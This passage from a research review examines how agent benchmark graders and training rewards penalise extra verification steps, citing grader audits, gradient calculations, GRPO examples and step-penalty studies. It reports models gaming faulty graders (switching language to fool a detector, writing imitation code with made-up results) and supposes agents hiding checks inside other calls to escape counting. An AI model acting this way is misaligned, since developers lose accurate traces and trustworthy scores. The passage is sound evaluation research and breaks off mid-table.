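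Some of the eight answers failed over tiny numerical differences. In Anthropic's example, the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. The developers had run each task three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range left no room for rounding. In other tasks, the grader rejected reasonable interpretations of ambiguous instructions, or correct techniques that the developers had not expected. The developers don't say how many of the eight tasks fall under each cause, and none of the causes they describe is an extra check by the agent.

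These errors attracted little attention when the benchmark was new, because the best agent scored only about 20%. As agents improve, genuine failures become rarer, so wrong verdicts make up a larger share of recorded failures.

Anthropic also describes a grading fault, unrelated to added steps, in tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Several tasks asked the agent to optimise something to a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models such as Claude lost marks for following the instruction, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

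METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a wider revision in which METR removed 15 of its original tasks and updated 53. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to cheat on. METR does not count the scoring errors separately, and 13 of the updates changed only the estimate of how long the task would take a person.

A few bad tasks can noticeably change a result. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reviewers read failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks. Some were ambiguous, and others assumed abilities the agent did not have. Removing those tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

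GPT-5's time horizon rose by about the same proportion, 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. If only the newer model made extra checks, a penalty for them would affect the comparison.

METR calls this correction "highly biased" because the reviewers looked only at failed runs. Such a review can find valid runs that were graded as failures, but not faulty runs that passed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of 150 failed runs from five benchmarks, has the same limitation. Its reviewers distinguish between false rejections, broken tasks that no agent could reasonably pass, and genuine failures by the agent.

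### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks based on real problems in open-source Python projects. The grader applies the agent's patch and runs hidden tests. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

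They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and would reject many correct solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the task description did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appears in the description. An agent that fixes the problem correctly but chooses another name will fail.

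The 59.4% applies only to the tasks the engineers reviewed, all of which had given a strong model trouble. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. The figure is also the share of tasks that are faulty, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

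Some tests were too strict and others too lenient. The engineers reported tests that barely checked the requested feature in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. OpenAI's filter selected tasks for review based on model attempts and records of failures, which may have made strict tests easier to find than lenient ones.

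Lenient grading also appears to be a large problem on SWE-bench Verified. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the original projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. They rejected some for code quality, but others because they did not fix the problem or broke other code.

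The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found a wrongly rejected patch for one of the 27 problems (3.7%). With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%.

This result is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, in tasks selected for difficulty, whereas the maintainers judged patches that agents had written. The maintainers were also strict, approving only 68% of the human patches METR showed them that their projects had already accepted.

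Another audit found a low rate of wrongful failures in physics. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on research tasks. The people who contributed the tasks read the agent's runs to explain each failure, and a second group checked their explanations. This review found that the graders had wrongly failed 9 of 168 runs, or 5.4%. The rate among valid runs must be higher, because the 168 include runs that deserved to fail.

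### How much of the error comes from extra checks

Few of these sources report any false rejections caused by extra checks.

| Source | What the reviewers found | Attributed to extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, review of 16 graders | 119 false rejections | 18 (15%), if the omitted query counts |
| *CORE-Bench is solved* | 8 tasks with valid answers marked wrong | None reported |
| METR, review of failed runs | 7 problematic tasks | None reported |
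| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | About 82 faulty tasks out of 138 | No such category |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 200 to 249 broken tasks out of 731 | No such category |

The design of the benchmarks explains much of this. SWE-bench graders run the finished code and CORE-Bench compares answers, so an agent can re-read a file ten times without affecting either result. These audits therefore provide evidence that graders often reject valid work, but not about how often a test that compares tool calls would reject a run like run A.

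Fault classifications can also hide the problem. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists five kinds of evaluation flaw: judge bias, mismatches between the specification and the grader, incomplete coverage, wrong tolerances, and failure to allow for randomness. A penalty for an extra check would probably count as a mismatch, along with many unrelated faults.

VerifierBench includes tasks in which graders compare tool calls, but its labels can treat an added call as an error. In one task, an agent must analyse DNA sequences using six expected calls. One hidden solution makes all six and adds another call to the same tool. The benchmark labels this solution invalid, so a generated grader that accepted it lost marks for a false acceptance. Under the same rule, a grader would also lose marks for accepting run A's repeated order lookup. Yin and colleagues caution against concluding from this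 example that every redundant call is invalid.

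## How a biased verdict can train checking away

A false rejection changes the agent only when someone acts on it. The developer may edit the agent's instructions, switch to another model, drop the rejected runs from a training set, or use the verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

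### Prompts, model choice, filtering and rewards

If an exact-match test keeps failing because the refund agent looks up the refund history, the quickest fix is to add a line such as "avoid unnecessary lookups" to the agent's instructions. The line applies to every customer, including those whose history the agent should check, but a developer can delete it as easily as they added it. Mullen and Gunderman's automatic prompt-rewriting loop could add the same line without anyone reading a trace.

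Choosing a different model doesn't change any of the models, but customers may get one that checks less. Small details of a test can decide which model is chosen. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, cites Liu and colleagues' finding that leaderboard rankings can flip after minor changes to the software around the models. A grader that fails one model for a check it habitually makes could also change the rankings.

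Developers also train models on recorded runs, usually after discarding the bad ones. The pipeline in *HyperTool* (2026) removes runs with malformed calls, tool errors or unresolved failures, and a language model then judges whether the evidence in each remaining run supports its answer. None of these rules targets extra checks, but removing runs with tool errors may also remove examples of an agent recovering by checking what happened. Filters can also favour longer runs, and Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenThoughts-Agent* that keeping the runs with more turns produced better training data.

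Rewards often combine several scores. *EnvFactory* (2026) adds a score for matching the reference calls to a score for the final state of the database, then subtracts a penalty for length. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises only the calls beyond a budget. Reinforcement learning can repeat a grading error thousands of times, and the effect on a single behaviour is easy to calculate.

### The gradient on the decision to check

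Suppose the refund agent decides once per run whether to make an extra check. It checks with probability p, which depends on an adjustable number z inside the model:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Let R₁ be the average reward of runs with the check and R₀ the average reward of runs without it. The average over all runs is:

R = p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₀

A policy-gradient method changes z in the direction that raises R. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so:

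dR/dz = p(1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an expression of the same form for a model choosing between good and bad answers. The factor p(1 − p) is never negative, so it affects only the speed of learning. It peaks at 0.25 when the agent checks in half its runs and drops to about 0.01 when it checks in 1% of them. The difference in average reward determines whether checking becomes more or less common.

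Suppose the agent truly succeeds in 95% of runs with the check and 90% of runs without it. Under a perfect grader the difference is +0.05, and the agent learns to check more. Now let the grader falsely reject a share f of the successful runs that contain a check, and make no other errors. Then R₁ = 0.95 × (1 − f) and R₀ = 0.90. The sign reverses when:

f > 1 − 0.90/0.95 ≈ 5.3%

The same calculation gives a threshold for any pair of success rates.

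| True success with the check | True success without it | False rejections that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 47.4% |
| 95% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 94% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Training can remove a check that prevents a one-in-a-thousand failure if the grader wrongly rejects slightly more than one in a thousand of the runs that contain it. The severity of the failure doesn't affect the reward, because a pass-or-fail grader gives 0 to both a duplicate refund of $5 and one of $50,000. An exact-match grader rejects every run with an extra check (f = 100%), so training would remove even the check in the first row.

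These thresholds assume that the grader catches every failure. If it misses a share *a* of failures, whether or not the run contains a check, the threshold is multiplied by (1 − *a*). With a grader that misses half of them, the check would start to lower the expected reward at a false-rejection rate of 2.6% instead of 5.3%. If the check prevents only double refunds and the grader never detects those, the check adds no reward, and any false rejection of it lowers the expected reward.

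Filtering has the same threshold. If a developer keeps only the runs that pass and trains the next model to imitate them, the ratio of checked to unchecked runs is multiplied by R₁/R₀. With false rejections at 20%, that is 0.76/0.90, or about 0.84. If each new model exactly reproduced the proportions in its training set, an agent that checked in half its runs would check in 46% after one round and 16% after ten.

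### Eight runs under GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common training method that compares each run with other attempts at the same task. The model attempts the task several times, often eight, and each run receives an advantage:

Advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and runs with a negative one less likely. Suppose the agent handles the same refund eight times. It checks the refund history in three runs, all of which are valid. Of the other five, four are valid and one pays the customer twice.

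| Runs | Advantage with a correct grader | Advantage with an exact-match grader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 valid runs with the check | +0.38 | −1 |
| 4 valid runs without it | +0.38 | +1 |
| 1 run that pays twice | −2.65 | −1 |

With the exact-match grader, training discourages the careful runs just as much as it discourages the double payment. If all eight runs had contained the check, they would all have received 0, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

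*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) calculates the average effect of a whole group when the method subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For eight runs, the effect is 7p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward, so the thresholds above still apply. Dividing by the standard deviation can move the threshold when different answers earn different amounts. With pass-or-fail rewards on a single task, it changes the size of the average update but not its sign.

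A small bias is hard to see in any one group. If checked runs truly succeed 95% of the time and unchecked runs 90%, but 10% of the successful checked runs are falsely rejected, checked runs earn 0.045 less reward on average. In a group with four checked and four unchecked runs, chance alone moves the observed difference by about 0.23, five times the bias. Averaged over 100 such groups, the chance variation shrinks to about 0.023, half the bias. Raoof and colleagues used 64 groups of eight runs for each training update, so at that scale two updates would be enough for the bias to show.

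A real benefit of checking can be just as hard to see. If one in a thousand unchecked runs fails, about one in 250 groups with four unchecked runs will contain such a failure.

### Training runs on either side of a threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether a threshold of this kind predicts what happens in training. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can report a bug and supply an input on which the function fails, which a program then verifies, or it can declare the function correct without evidence. Declaring the function correct always earns a fixed reward, even when the function has a bug. Reporting a bug earns a larger reward, but only if the program confirms the failure.

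If the model's evidence holds up often enough, looking for bugs brings a higher average reward than declaring everything correct. The researchers varied the ratio of these two average rewards across seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. They called a run collapsed if, at the end, the model gave the honest answer at most 20% of the time. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

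Below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve. In each of nine pairs of runs, one run used a real checker and the other gave rewards at random with the same initial probability. All nine random-reward runs collapsed. With the real checker, five runs survived and two ended between survival and collapse, because practice made the model's evidence more reliable and so raised its average reward. A refund agent whose runs fail because they contain a check is closer to the random-reward case, since checking more skilfully does not help it pass.

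The experiments also suggest that a habit can spread between tasks. Before training on the logic puzzles, an update on one kind of puzzle changed the model's answers on the other kind almost as much as on its own. If checking works the same way, rejecting checks on routine refunds would also make the agent less likely to check suspicious refunds. Some of the collapses looked permanent, with at most 3% honest answers left. One reason is the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero when a behaviour is rare, because even a correct reward then has few examples to reinforce. If a shop repaired its grader after the agent had stopped checking, the agent might not start again.

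### Random errors and the factor J

The thresholds depend on false rejections falling specifically on checked runs. Systematic errors can be concentrated on those runs, but random errors are not, because they depend only on whether a run is valid.

Suppose a share s of runs is valid, and the grader makes random errors at fixed rates. The average reward is:

s × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − s) × false acceptance rate = false acceptance rate + J × s

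Here J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, also known as the Youden index. The false acceptance rate adds equally to the averages for checked and unchecked runs, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving J times the true difference in success. With 20% false rejections and 10% false acceptances, J is 0.7, and the true difference of 0.05 shrinks to 0.035, which still favours checking. A grader that rejects 20% of all valid runs at random therefore still rewards checking, while one that rejects only 6% of valid checked runs and makes no other mistakes trains the agent to stop checking.

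Rad and colleagues tested the effect of J by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight. They flipped the grader's verdicts at random and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
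| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved even when the grader rejected 70% of its correct programs. Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change the final result. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so the table is better evidence that errors slow learning than that they leave the final result unchanged. Gupta and Joshi also found exceptions in their review. For example, one Llama model collapsed when the grader reversed its verdicts on 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4.

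The theory also predicts that when several kinds of correct answer compete, the one most common at the start will crowd out the others, even under a perfect grader. An agent that seldom checks might therefore lose the habit even if the grader has no bias against checking.

### Models that learned to avoid English

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with graders that made systematic errors. The models did arithmetic with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each trained for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four attempts at each question. With a correct grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

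One faulty grader rejected any correct answer that contained a common marker for displaying formulas. The models first stopped using the marker, then learned the arithmetic, eventually doing about as well as they did with a correct grader.

A harsher grader rejected every answer that language-detection software classified as English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but the rejection rate fell quickly as Qwen began answering in Chinese and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the software misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than with the formula marker.

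Egashira and colleagues conclude that systematic false rejections affect training much as random noise does, delaying it but leaving final performance much the same. They note an exception when the grader rejects everything in some subject area, which leaves the model nothing to learn from there. False acceptances were more damaging. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", OLMo learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

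The conclusion about false rejections holds because the language of an answer has no bearing on whether the sum is right, whereas a useful check does affect the result. The refund agent succeeds in 95% of runs when it checks and 90% when it doesn't. If it checks in half its runs, its true success rate is 92.5%, but an exact-match grader passes only 45% of runs because it rejects every run that includes the check. After training removes the check, the developer sees the score double to 90%, although the true success rate has fallen to 90%.

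OLMo's trick also suggests that an agent might hide the check instead of dropping it. If the grader counts tool calls, an agent that can write scripts might read the order and issue the refund in a single call. The customer would still be protected, but the developer would learn less from the trace about what the agent did.

### Natural error rates

Egashira and colleagues chose their graders' errors by hand. Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for graders in practical use, and many are well above 5%. Rule-based graders reject 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

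These rates are not directly comparable with the 5.3% threshold. Most of the rejections come from notation and formatting, and if they fall equally on runs with and without a check, they weaken the signal without reversing it. If a grader falsely rejects 10% of valid unchecked runs, it has to reject more than 14.7% of valid checked runs before the agent learns to stop checking. None of the reported rates measures how much more often the grader rejects checked runs, which is the difference that matters. VerifierBench shows that generated graders can reject harmless lookups, but nobody trained an agent on those verdicts.

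In the review's second example of a model adapting to its grader's format, the model learned to put its answers in a LaTeX box because a popular mathematics checker required one. Naturally occurring false rejections can also do lasting harm. In one study, a model trained with an ordinary rule-based checker finished at 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a second checker corrected false rejections.

### What is known about agents

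Almost all of this evidence concerns mathematics and programming. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi state that "Training studies of agentic verification do not yet exist", meaning that researchers had audited the graders of agent tasks but had not studied how the graders' errors affect training.

*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model to combine tool calls, changing only the reward. On tasks that needed five or six calls, the model reached 0% accuracy when rewarded for matching reference calls, and 90% when rewarded for well-formed calls, successful execution and a correct answer, by any path. *TIER* attributes the difference to the first reward pushing the model away from valid solutions that departed from the reference. That can be only part of the explanation, because a third reward, for correct format and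 a correct final answer alone, also produced 0% on these tasks and did worse than reference matching on tasks that needed two to four calls. Feedback on intermediate steps seems to matter at least as much as freedom to choose the path.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026, *VeriCUA*) trained agents to operate ordinary computer programs. They also trained a grader to decide what to inspect in those programs after the agent had finished, such as a saved file, and when to stop. Using the grader's verdicts as the reward raised the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts by 3.21 percentage points. Better grading can produce a better agent, but this result measures task completion, not how often the agent checks its own work.

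### From format to caution

The claim that a biased grader would train an agent to check less is an inference. Training works the same way whether the grader rejects a language, a formula marker or a lookup, and models have been shown to learn to avoid the first two. But an agent decides whether to check after seeing what its tools return, so it might learn to skip only the checks that never help.

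The closest direct evidence concerns a different form of caution, admitting ignorance. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on mathematics problems that all had answers. The models could reply "I don't know", but that reply never earned a reward. After training, they almost never used it, even when a problem had no solution, and refusal rates fell by more than 80% in some cases. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, one model refused 90% of the unanswerable problems in a test set instead of 2%, but its accuracy on school mathematics was 85% instead of 90%. The same change hardly raised a smaller model's refusal rate.

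The grader made no mistakes in that experiment. The models lost a useful habit because it never helped them on the training tasks. Similarly, if an agent practises only on refunds where every tool works, checking makes no difference to its success, so the smallest bias against checking is enough to discourage it.

Rewarding caution directly can make a model too cautious. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models to search for answers, and a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led one model to refuse 99.9% of the time. This is the expected result of gradient training whenever trying to answer earns less than 0.05 on average.

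Reinforcement learning can also make an agent correct itself more or less often. Raoof and colleagues trained two agents from the same starting model with the same method, changing only the source of the training tasks. One agent made 31% more tool calls than before training and used 81% more phrases that signal self-correction. The other made 8% fewer calls and used 59% fewer such phrases. A judge model preferred the trained version in both cases, partly because the second agent had been stuck in loops of malformed calls before training. Fewer corrections can mean less caution or less confusion, so counting them is not enough to tell whether an agent has become less careful.

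*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides a good model for an experiment on whether biased verdicts train checking away, and a reason not to assume that they do. Zhang trained small models on the same 250 programming tasks with the same random seeds and computing budget, changing only the tests that supplied the reward. The weaker tests often accepted wrong programs and inflated the training score by 8.37 points. Yet after 400 steps, models trained on them were only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

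A similar experiment for checking would need an environment in which tools sometimes fail, so that a read-only check raises true success from, say, 90% to 95%. The starting agent should check in some runs but not all. Researchers would then train copies of it with different graders:

| Grader | Valid runs it rejects | Predicted effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | Increases |
| Random errors | 10% of all valid runs | Increases more slowly |
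| Slightly biased | 2% of valid runs with a check | Increases more slowly |
| More biased | 10% of valid runs with a check | Decreases |
| Exact match | All valid runs with a check | Decreases quickly |

Researchers would test the agent on new tasks, including some where skipping the check causes a failure, and measure true success and how often the agent checks. They would also need to look for checks that the agent had hidden inside other calls. If checking also declined under the correct grader, something other than biased grading would be the cause, perhaps the tendency of common solutions to crowd out rare ones. The experiment should include a kind of check that no grader penalises, such as asking the customer to confirm an amount. If that check also became rarer under the biased graders, the agent would have learned to be less careful in general, rather than to avoid one particular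 call.

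## What step penalties and call budgets do in training

In the previous section, the grader wrongly failed runs that contained a check. A training reward can also discourage checks by design, if it penalises the agent's steps. Run A then gets a lower reward than a shorter run, even if the grader correctly passes it.

### Why designers charge for steps

Step penalties and call budgets are mainly meant to save money and time. Each call makes later turns more expensive, and the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also counts the costs of tools, memory and retries.

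A step penalty can also discourage loops. Ye and colleagues describe runs in which an agent repeats nearly the same call until it reaches the call limit, so it never answers.

Training can produce extra calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that learned to run Python or search for information even for elementary arithmetic and simple common-sense questions. Rewards based on recall, the share of expected calls that the agent made, have a similar effect. If unexpected calls aren't penalised, an agent can raise its score by making many calls, because some will match the expected ones. *Synthesize and Reward* gives this as the reason for its penalty.

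### Caps, charges and efficiency scores

The simplest control is a cap on the number of calls, such as the 20-call limit in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Calls below the limit carry no penalty. Chen and colleagues object that a low cap can cut off a valid run before it finishes, which also makes it harder to identify the useful steps during training.

A fixed penalty per call applies from the first call. Chen and colleagues argue that uniform penalties can suppress useful calls on hard questions, and that a strong penalty early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools altogether. Other methods therefore penalise only calls beyond a budget, or compare each run with the shortest successful attempt at the same task.

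Developers may use efficiency scores on benchmarks to choose a model, although the scores don't train it directly. *OTC* (2025), a paper on training models to use fewer tools, reports tool productivity, or correct answers per tool call. Suppose one refund agent makes six calls per run and succeeds 95% of the time, while another makes four and succeeds 90% of the time. Their tool productivity is 0.158 and 0.225 respectively, so the less reliable agent scores over 40% higher.

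Ye and colleagues use a score that, for a single agent, is its success rate times the number of calls left under the cap. With a cap of 20, the careful agent scores 0.95 × 14 = 13.3 and the other scores 0.90 × 16 = 14.4. Yang and colleagues instead recommend comparing success rates within the same budget, or costs at similar success rates. With a budget of six calls, the careful agent does better, with a success rate of 0.95 against 0.90.

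### IBM's PROVE

*Synthesize and Reward*, published in June 2026, describes PROVE (Programmatic Rewards On Verified Environments), IBM's method for training agents on tasks with several tool calls. The agent practises on 20 test services, including a bank, a shop and an email system, which together offer 343 tools. The reward has five parts.

| Part of the reward | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
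| Validity | Whether each call names a real tool, has the required arguments and runs without error | 0.5 |
| Coverage | Share of reference calls made, with each one after the calls it depends on | 0.5 |
| Tool names | Share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference | 0.2 |
| Argument values | How closely the arguments match the reference | 0.1 |
| Efficiency | Penalty for calls beyond the budget | 0.15 |

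For a reference with n calls, the budget and the efficiency penalty are:

Budget = n + ⌈β × n⌉

Penalty = −α × max(0, calls − budget) / budget

The brackets mean rounding up. IBM sets α (the penalty strength) and β (the slack) both to 0.5. The four-call refund therefore has a budget of six, and run A gets no efficiency penalty. With no slack (β = 0), the budget is four and run A's penalty is −0.5 × 2/4 = −0.25, which lowers the total reward by 0.0375 after weighting.

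Run A also loses reward on the tool-name part, even when it stays within the budget. Its refund-history call is not in the reference, so only five of its six calls count, which lowers its reward by 0.033. The second order lookup does not lower the reward, because the reference already contains that tool. The table shows each run's total, out of a maximum of 1.3, assuming that every call runs without error, the arguments are right, and the refund depends on the identity check.

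| Run | Reward with 50% slack | Reward with no slack |
|---|---|---|
| A: two added read-only calls | 1.267 | 1.229 |
| B: no identity check | 1.175 at most | 1.175 at most |
| C: two refunds | 1.300 | 1.281 |
| D: refund before identity check | 1.175 | 1.175 |

Unlike F1, this reward ranks run A above run B. But with the slack, run C earns full marks, because its second refund fits within the budget, uses an expected tool and runs without error. None of the reward's five parts checks the payments afterwards.

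The small weights can still put strong pressure on the agent, because PROVE trains with GRPO, which rescales reward differences within each group. If half of a group's runs look like run A and the other half follow the reference exactly, the advantages are −1 and +1, and they would be the same if the reward difference were ten times as large.

PROVE is stricter still about requests that the agent should answer without tools. In 1,122 of its 13,517 training examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise, so an agent that looks something up before correctly declining such a request gets 0.

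IBM tested each part of the reward by retraining one model, Qwen3-4B, with that part removed or changed. The table shows the most relevant results. T-Eval tests tool-use skills, such as planning and reviewing, separately.

| Reward used in training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full reward, with 50% slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
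| No efficiency penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Efficiency penalty with no slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No tool-name part | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |

Removing the slack lowered scores by 6.6 points on BFCL Multi-Turn and 3.1 on τ²-bench, while removing the penalty altogether lowered them by 4.0 and 0.1. A strict budget was therefore worse than no budget on both benchmarks, and on τ²-bench it left the model only half a point above where it started. IBM's explanation is that complex tasks can need calls for exploring or gathering information, and a budget with no slack penalises those calls. T-Eval was an exception, with a gain of 0.4.

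The BFCL result is less reliable than it looks. The paper gives one score per version, with no error range. When IBM generated the training data with a different teacher model, Qwen3-4B's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, almost as much as when IBM removed the slack. The paper describes the comparison between teachers as "within noise". The τ²-bench result is somewhat stronger evidence, because changing the teacher moved that score by only 0.4 points.

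All three benchmarks measure task success. If a model trained with a strict budget does worse, it may be because it checks less or because it gathers too little information to begin with, and the ablation cannot show which. The tool-name part involves a trade-off, because it penalises an unlisted lookup, but removing it lowered the BFCL score by 6.0 points.

### Comparison with the shortest successful run

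A designer who has no reference sequence can take the standard from the agent's own attempts. *OTC* compares each run with the successful attempt that used the fewest calls. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by a coefficient of this type. If the shortest correct run made n calls, the coefficient for a run with m calls is:

sin(mπ / (m + n))

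This formula applies when both numbers are above zero. The coefficient is 1 when m equals n and falls as the agent adds calls. If the shortest correct refund took four calls, run A's coefficient is 0.951.

The standard depends on how accurately the grader identifies correct runs. If the grader checks only that a refund was processed, run B passes with three calls and keeps its full reward, while the coefficient is 0.975 for a run that followed the reference exactly and 0.866 for run A. A single undetected omission would make every proper run in the group look wasteful.

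Ye and colleagues object that this standard tightens as the agent's runs get shorter. They also report that a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a conventional efficiency reward collapsed partway through training towards making no tool calls. Once every attempt in a group makes the same number of calls, the penalty no longer distinguishes between them, so it gives the model no reason to start calling tools again.

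Published results conflict on how much such penalties reduce accuracy. *OTC* reports up to 68.3% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports accuracy losses for OTC, including one of 14.2%, and better results for its own penalty, which varies with question difficulty. The comparison allowed OTC three calls per question and AdaTIR only one, so the conditions were not equal.

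Ye and colleagues' own method, CARE-PO, sets a call budget for each task before training. For each run, it calculates x, the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the required evidence the run failed to collect. An agent therefore gains nothing by skipping the calls that would have supplied the evidence. By default, the method multiplies the reward by 1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − x), where tanh is a curve that levels off at −1 and 1. If the budget is four calls and run A collects all the evidence, x is 1.5 and the run keeps 77% of its reward. Any run that completes the task still earns more than any run that fails, provided the grader can distinguish them.

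CARE-PO counts a call twice if its tool, arguments and result closely match those of an earlier call. Suppose an agent looks up an order before and after issuing a refund. If the refund goes through, the order record changes, so the second lookup is not a repeat. If the refund silently fails, the record stays the same and the second lookup counts twice, even though it revealed the failure.

The number of calls stayed well above zero for all three model sizes that Ye and colleagues trained. One training run can produce both a setting that makes fewer calls and a more thorough one, and the user chooses between them in the prompt. Five of the six settings outscored the original models on GAIA with fewer calls. On four other sets of questions, the 9-billion-parameter model made fewer calls but answered fewer questions correctly.

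### Checking can decline without a penalty

Agents can also stop using tools when calls carry no penalty. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VERLTOOL*, trained a model to turn questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. The model could run a query and see the result before it answered. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no penalty for calls.

After several dozen training steps, the number of calls dropped rapidly. Jiang and colleagues explain that the model had gradually memorised the results to expect, so it had less need to check its queries by running them. Its accuracy on the Spider benchmark was 83.9%, matching a specialised system, so the change did no visible harm there. An agent that predicts results instead of looking them up might do worse on a database that differs from its training data.

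This is the most direct report here of verification declining in training, but the published curve counts all calls, including any the model made to explore the database. A useless check should also carry no penalty under this reward, so the explanation does not fully account for the decline. The five-turn limit may have contributed, or longer runs may have failed more often for other reasons.

The same paper describes a model that answered questions about images and could zoom in on details. Without a special reward for using its tools, it stopped using them within a few training steps, even though they seem to have been useful. Jiang and colleagues then added a reward for using a tool whenever fewer than 30% of the attempts at a question did so. The model trained with this reward scored 82.7% on a visual search benchmark, compared with 78.8% for one rewarded for accuracy alone. Zooming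 in is not always a form of checking, but the result shows that rewarding correct answers does not reliably preserve helpful behaviour.

Tool use increased in a third task, web search. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the model needing information it could not memorise. However, the reward for that task included 0.1 for calling a tool, which could explain part of the increase.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OPENTHINKIMG*, saw a similar decline with charts. Their model could read text, mark points and draw reference lines on a chart, and its reward depended only on the answer. Average tool use fell from about 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 training steps, while the answers grew longer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% before reinforcement learning to 59.4% after it. Su and colleagues interpret the decline in tool use as greater efficiency, and the rise in accuracy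 supports that interpretation.

These averages do not show how many of the lost calls were checks. To find out, researchers would need to label the verification steps in runs from before and after training, and compare models trained with and without the step penalty. Raoof and colleagues' count of self-correction phrases, in the previous section, comes closer, but their experiment did not test a step penalty.

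### When fewer calls came with better results

Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence in favour of penalties. Their models judge whether tables, charts and figures support a scientific claim, and can use tools to extract a row or column, convert a chart to text or enlarge part of a figure. The researchers trained one version of a model with the efficiency coefficient and one without it, kept the rest of the reward the same, and tested both with a prompt that encouraged tool use.

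| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per example | 1.05 | 0.74 |
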